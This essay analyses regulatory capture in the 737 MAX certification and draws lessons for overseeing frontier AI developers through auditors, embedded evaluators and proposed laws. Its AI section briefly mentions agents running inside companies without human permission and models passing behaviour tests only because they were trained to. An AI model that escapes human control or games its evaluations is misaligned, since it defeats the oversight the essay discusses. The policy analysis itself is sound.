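- **Batteries on the 787.** According to a former FAA engineer, a colleague proposed a steel enclosure to contain fires. Managers left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which did without one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required an enclosure.

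None of these disputes concerned MCAS, because the FAA engineers who might have objected to it did not know how it had changed. But the disputes suggest that managers were inclined to favour Boeing, which could have made staff less willing to press the company on other matters. An FAA staff survey, run from October 2019 to February 2020, supports this. Among respondents in the certification service, 56% thought that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the 7,147 employees in the wider safety organisation took part, and the survey took place after two crashes had damaged the agency's reputation.

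### Deception of a group that had delegated nothing

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, not Boeing's ODA unit, decided what training pilots needed. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving this group about MCAS. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had done so, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to avoid prosecution.

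In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group to let Boeing leave the system out of the flight manual. The group agreed. House investigators could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two events, and Forkner may not yet have known about the redesign. In November 2016 he saw MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. According to the Justice Department, he and the colleague then concealed what they had learned, and the group left MCAS out of its final report on training.

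A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that the company had made him a scapegoat. Boeing's own admissions still stand, but the acquittal makes it less certain who deceived whom. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaching the 2021 agreement, then settled with the company again, and a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025.

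It is unclear whether the FAA would have recognised the danger if Boeing had told it everything, which is the question Rilinger would ask. The training group would probably have asked more questions about software that could repeatedly push the nose down at low speed. But the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign and apparently saw nothing alarming in it. They may not have known about the single sensor or the ten-second result, and the change looks much less dangerous to someone unaware of them.

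After the Lion Air crash the FAA knew the MAX had a safety problem, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the fault, but the directive did not mention MCAS. In a risk analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It did not ground the aircraft until 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The day before, Boeing's chief executive had called President Trump to argue that the aircraft was safe.

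The FAA's conduct in these months looks more like capture than its certification of the plane does, because it knew of a lethal hazard and gave Boeing time to fix it. But the FAA may have made an honest mistake. It expected pilots who had read the directive to cope almost every time, so it judged the risk over a few months to be small.

The FAA's later conduct adds to the suspicion. Staff working for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, while the MAX was grounded, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. By September 2020 the FAA had not penalised Boeing for the broken sensor alert. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who had led the House investigation, asked the inspector general to find out why.

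### Two official reviews

The Transportation Secretary had also appointed a special committee to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. It reported on 16 January 2020, and the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that the agency responded with a plan of improvements that May. The committee recommended keeping delegation. Experts consistently told it that treating the MAX as an entirely new design would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", because a new design would have had to meet modern rules that the 737 did not. One such rule requires a crew-alerting system that ranks simultaneous warnings. The FAA had exempted the MAX from this rule after Boeing argued that fitting such a system would be impractical and expensive.

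In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process still left the FAA without a complete understanding of Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash. The OIG also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not make its members independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations. The OIG's website lists two as open, one on new technology in old designs and the other on the procedures of the Aircraft Evaluation Group. Both bear directly on what went wrong with MCAS.

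The inspector general's earlier timeline reported undue pressure on ODA members during the years of the MAX's certification, but none of the cases related directly to the MAX. The official record on the design of MCAS therefore points mainly to concealment, poor communication inside the FAA and too few engineers.

Industry may have exerted its influence earlier, on the rules of delegation. In 2012 a committee on speeding up certification, co-chaired by FAA manager Ali Bahrami and a Boeing ODA official, recommended changes that led the FAA to expand ODA. Bahrami then worked for the aerospace industry's trade association before returning to the FAA in 2017 to run aviation safety. This evidence is closer to the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for, but falls short because Congress also wanted faster certification and the FAA had its own reasons to save staff time.

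### The laws of 2018 and 2020

Doug Anderson, a former FAA lawyer, told the *New York Times* that the agency's 2018 reauthorization act "mandated regulatory capture". The act, which Boeing and other manufacturers had lobbied for, required the FAA to delegate fully to companies with ODA status unless it could give a safety or public-interest reason not to. This made it harder for the agency to take work back. President Trump signed the act on 5 October 2018, 19 months after the FAA had certified the MAX and 24 days before the first crash. The act therefore cannot explain how MCAS won approval, but it does show that Congress wanted the FAA to delegate more.

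After the crashes, Congress tightened the rules on delegation. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each person whom a manufacturer selects for its ODA unit. The FAA must also check the assumptions about pilot behaviour behind a critical system before it delegates the findings on that system. If this rule had applied in 2016, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption. The act also bans interference with ODA members and, as HSToday noted, allows larger fines. In February 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size, to settle two cases that included allegations of such interference.

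The act barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and it asked for relief. Congress lifted the deadline and required other safety changes instead.

The act also created an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture, and the FAA published the panel's report in February 2024. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations. ODA members still doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the ODA unit to shield its members from their managers, but the panel thought the company could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

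### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without its four bolts. The fault lay in how Boeing had built that aircraft, not in the type design. In response, the FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 a month.

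The accident suggests that direct government inspection is not a sufficient remedy. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for all new MAX aircraft in 2019, so the accident aircraft had already passed the government's final check. Interior panels cover the bolts by that stage, so an inspector cannot see them.

In July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had withdrawn this authority for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The decision covers individual aircraft as they leave the factory and does not let Boeing approve a new design or another system like MCAS. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that Boeing and the FAA had issued the certificates in alternate weeks since September 2025 and had reached similar findings. FAA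 administrator Bryan Bedford said that inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. The door plug failure supports this argument, since an inspector on the assembly line is more likely to notice missing bolts than one checking the finished aircraft.

The trial is weaker evidence about rare failures. At roughly 40 MAX aircraft a month, Boeing's staff would have certified about 200 in ten months of alternate weeks. If they let through one aircraft in 1,000 with a serious defect that an FAA inspector would have caught, the chance that none of the 200 had such a defect is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing results, so it had a strong reason to be careful until it got its authority back.

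Boeing is building more aircraft. The FAA had raised the monthly limit to 47 by the summer of 2026, and Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, called the decision a significant milestone for the company as it increases production. An employee who refuses to certify an aircraft now delays a delivery their employer wants to make. The FAA can safely leave that decision to Boeing if it keeps enough inspectors in the factories and if employees do not suffer for refusing.

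## Lessons drawn for the regulation of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies build these systems and do most of the safety testing themselves. Congress has not created a regulator that oversees these companies as the FAA oversees Boeing. Writers on AI policy therefore use the 737 MAX and Fukushima cases to argue about how such a regulator should work and who should check the companies in the meantime.

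### Who should check the developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the 737 MAX to argue for independent third-party auditors. These would be private organisations that see confidential information inside an AI company and publish conclusions outsiders can rely on. They would examine the whole company, including how managers make safety decisions and which models staff use before any release.

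One of their recommendations is that an audit finding should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind it stop holding. Such a rule would have reopened the safety assessment of MCAS after Boeing redesigned the system in 2016.

Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to trust the company. The best current practice in AI is at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues accept that audits at the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor at the lowest level would probably have missed Boeing's ten-second simulator result, as the FAA did.

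Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and would do this auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This is a reason to look at proposals that give more of the work to government, though it does not make the paper's argument wrong.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for airliners, nuclear plants' cyber security and company accounts. Government bodies did more of the auditing where an accident could badly harm outsiders, where people understood the risks poorly, where checking a company's claims was expensive or required sensitive information, and where a few firms dominated the market. Stein and colleagues think much of this describes frontier AI. They want public bodies to take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access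 to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could review a company's governance and run tests that look only at a model's outputs. A jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows who does the auditing, not whether it works. Aviation shows how much this limitation matters, because they class it as a sector in which public bodies are heavily involved at every step, yet the FAA left most of the certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing.

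*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes a market in regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would watch the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that won customers by being lenient. As in the FAA's ODA programme, private employees would do most of the checking, but they would work for a separate firm instead of the company being checked. The government would still need people who could recognise a lenient regulator, and the FAA's thinly staffed Boeing office shows how easily a government can run short of them.

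*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses Japan's nuclear governance before 2011 to warn against formal compliance, where a company satisfies the rules on paper but leaves the hazard in place. TEPCO's incomplete earthquake report on Unit 5, which NISA accepted, is an example. An AI company could similarly publish a long risk report that leaves out the most dangerous uses of its models.

### Five questions about an evaluator

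In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had started work at the company by mid-October. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

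The independence of such an evaluator depends on who selects and pays it, what it may see and publish, and who can stop a release. The table lists these terms for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluators? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve the staff it sends |
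| Who pays them? | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment; Anthropic provides equipment, workspace and free use of AI models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides equipment, workspace and computing |
| What may they see? | Six METR employees have employee-like access | For six weeks, a handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on any further request |
| What may they publish? | Their own reports, with no company veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information | Their own report, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can request redactions |
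| Who can stop a release? | Anthropic | OpenAI |

METR can study a company's unreleased models only if the company lets it in. It does not seem to need Anthropic's money, since METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its dependence on access has already affected its work. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also let any company withdraw silently, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and then left.

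METR's next big study at Anthropic shows what better access can achieve. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the team, who declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

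Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since training methods are valuable to competitors. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main conclusion, much as the FAA had to trust Boeing's on MCAS, although METR could tell the public how much evidence was missing.

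METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. After an earlier review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of another risk report. Boeing's authorized representatives were in a much weaker position because Boeing employed them. Anthropic cannot dismiss METR's staff, although it can end their access.

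Critics think this power makes the arrangement worthless. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that it has no authority Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Kwak would expect cultural capture in this setting. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, but the published disagreements are evidence that METR is at least a partial check.

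OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman promised, and Transluce agrees that its access falls short of that. Assessors also may not publish results about internal models, which include some of the systems the public knows least about. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

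Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. At Boeing, individual engineers and pilots held some of the most important knowledge about MCAS, so a similar rule there could have kept much of it out of an auditor's report.

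The word "assessor" also covers quite different jobs. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers so they can improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

### What Congress and the White House propose

Nobody outside the two companies can stop a release under these agreements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would change this, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

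- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would then choose the evaluators, and a company could not end their access.
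- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, would set no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, included independent audits and scaled its requirements to the size of the developer.

A frontier AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would have the conflict of roles that NISA had inside METI, because the department exists partly to promote American business. Japan moved nuclear regulation out of METI after the Fukushima accident.

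The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the developers choose and pay these auditors themselves, the deadline will produce more audits without making the auditors more independent.

Anthropic has also been circulating its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make dangerous releases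 legally harder to prevent than they are now.

The draft bill is not yet capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. Like the Japanese utilities' negotiating plans, it is evidence that a company sought a particular policy, but policy has not moved towards it. The draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act but stronger than no regulation, and a company that wanted no regulation would have little reason to write a bill that let a court block its products.

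For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems policymakers take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten pointed to influence over academic research, nine to control of information, seven to the companies' social status and seven to the media. These counts do not measure how much each channel changed policy, and 17 interviews are too few to rank the channels with confidence. The experts worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation, which is closer to corrosive capture than to the barriers against competitors that Stigler described.

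### Where the comparison with aviation and nuclear power fails

Boeing's engineers could check parts of the MAX against written airworthiness rules, but AI evaluators have much less to check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour only because it was trained to pass such tests. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to focus on producing and publishing evidence.

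This weakens the case for copying aviation certification, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. A licence does little to ensure safety if nobody can specify what a safe model has to do. Without that specification, capture is also harder to detect, because Carpenter and Moss's standard for diagnosing it requires a clear statement of what the public interest was. Developers know most about their systems and can influence what experts regard as normal practice, as Japanese power companies did when they helped write the tsunami assessment method that NISA adopted. Publishing the evidence would give outside scientists a chance to object before a method that suits developers became the standard.

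Aviation expertise is concentrated too, but the FAA has long experience of airliners and can require a manufacturer to show its work. AI evaluators often have to study systems that even the developers do not fully understand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The Hamaoka case supports her point about repeatable tests, since the regulator never saw the simulations the company discarded.

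The legal position differs even more. An authorized representative at Boeing exercises the FAA's authority, and the agency can take that authority back. METR exercises no government authority at Anthropic because no agency has delegated any to it. Voluntary evaluation of AI looks more like the severe-accident measures that Japanese operators chose for themselves than like ODA. Nobody forced those operators to cover earthquakes and tsunamis. Anthropic could likewise drop the check on its computing power because METR had no way to insist on it.

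A voluntary scheme cannot suffer regulatory capture in the strict sense, because there is no regulator to capture, but it risks becoming a reason not to create one. Japan made severe-accident measures compulsory only after the Fukushima meltdowns. The voluntary AI schemes could also help legislators create a regulator, since METR's complaints about redactions and limited access show which powers a public evaluator would need.

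### Objections to auditors and licences

Auditors who depend on their clients can be captured as well. If a company may choose its auditor, it has reason to choose a lenient one, and even honest auditors make mistakes that it can exploit. Suppose each auditor has a chance f of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and that their errors are independent. A company that privately consults k auditors and publishes only the most favourable result will obtain at least one pass with probability

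1 − (1 − f)^k.

If each auditor has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model, a company that can choose among five has about a 41% chance of finding one who will pass it, even if all five are honest.

Brundage and colleagues anticipate this problem. They want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want new ways of paying auditors and a body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

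There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants usually chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Random assignment and central payment could transfer to AI fairly easily. Repeat measurements would be harder, because inspectors have an agreed way to measure a chimney's emissions but may have none for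 testing whether a model is deceptive.

If public bodies evaluated frontier AI, developers could not choose their own auditors, but the evaluators could still be captured in other ways. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was a government agency, yet it seemed to court the banks that paid its fees. Stein and colleagues suggest funding AI evaluation with a mix of public money and industry fees. Fees are less dangerous if every developer has to pay them and none can choose another regulator.

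Licensing raises the older worry that established firms will use regulation to keep competitors out, as Stigler predicted. The cost of lawyers, evaluators and months of delay might ruin a small developer but not a large one. Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act replied that its requirements depended on a developer's size and that it focused on the handful of companies building the most advanced models. That protects small firms working on weaker systems but does less for a newcomer that wants to build a frontier model. The newcomer's model could be as dangerous as an established company's and would need the same scrutiny. A government could lower the barrier without letting an untested model through, by paying for a newcomer's first evaluation or setting deadlines for its own decisions.
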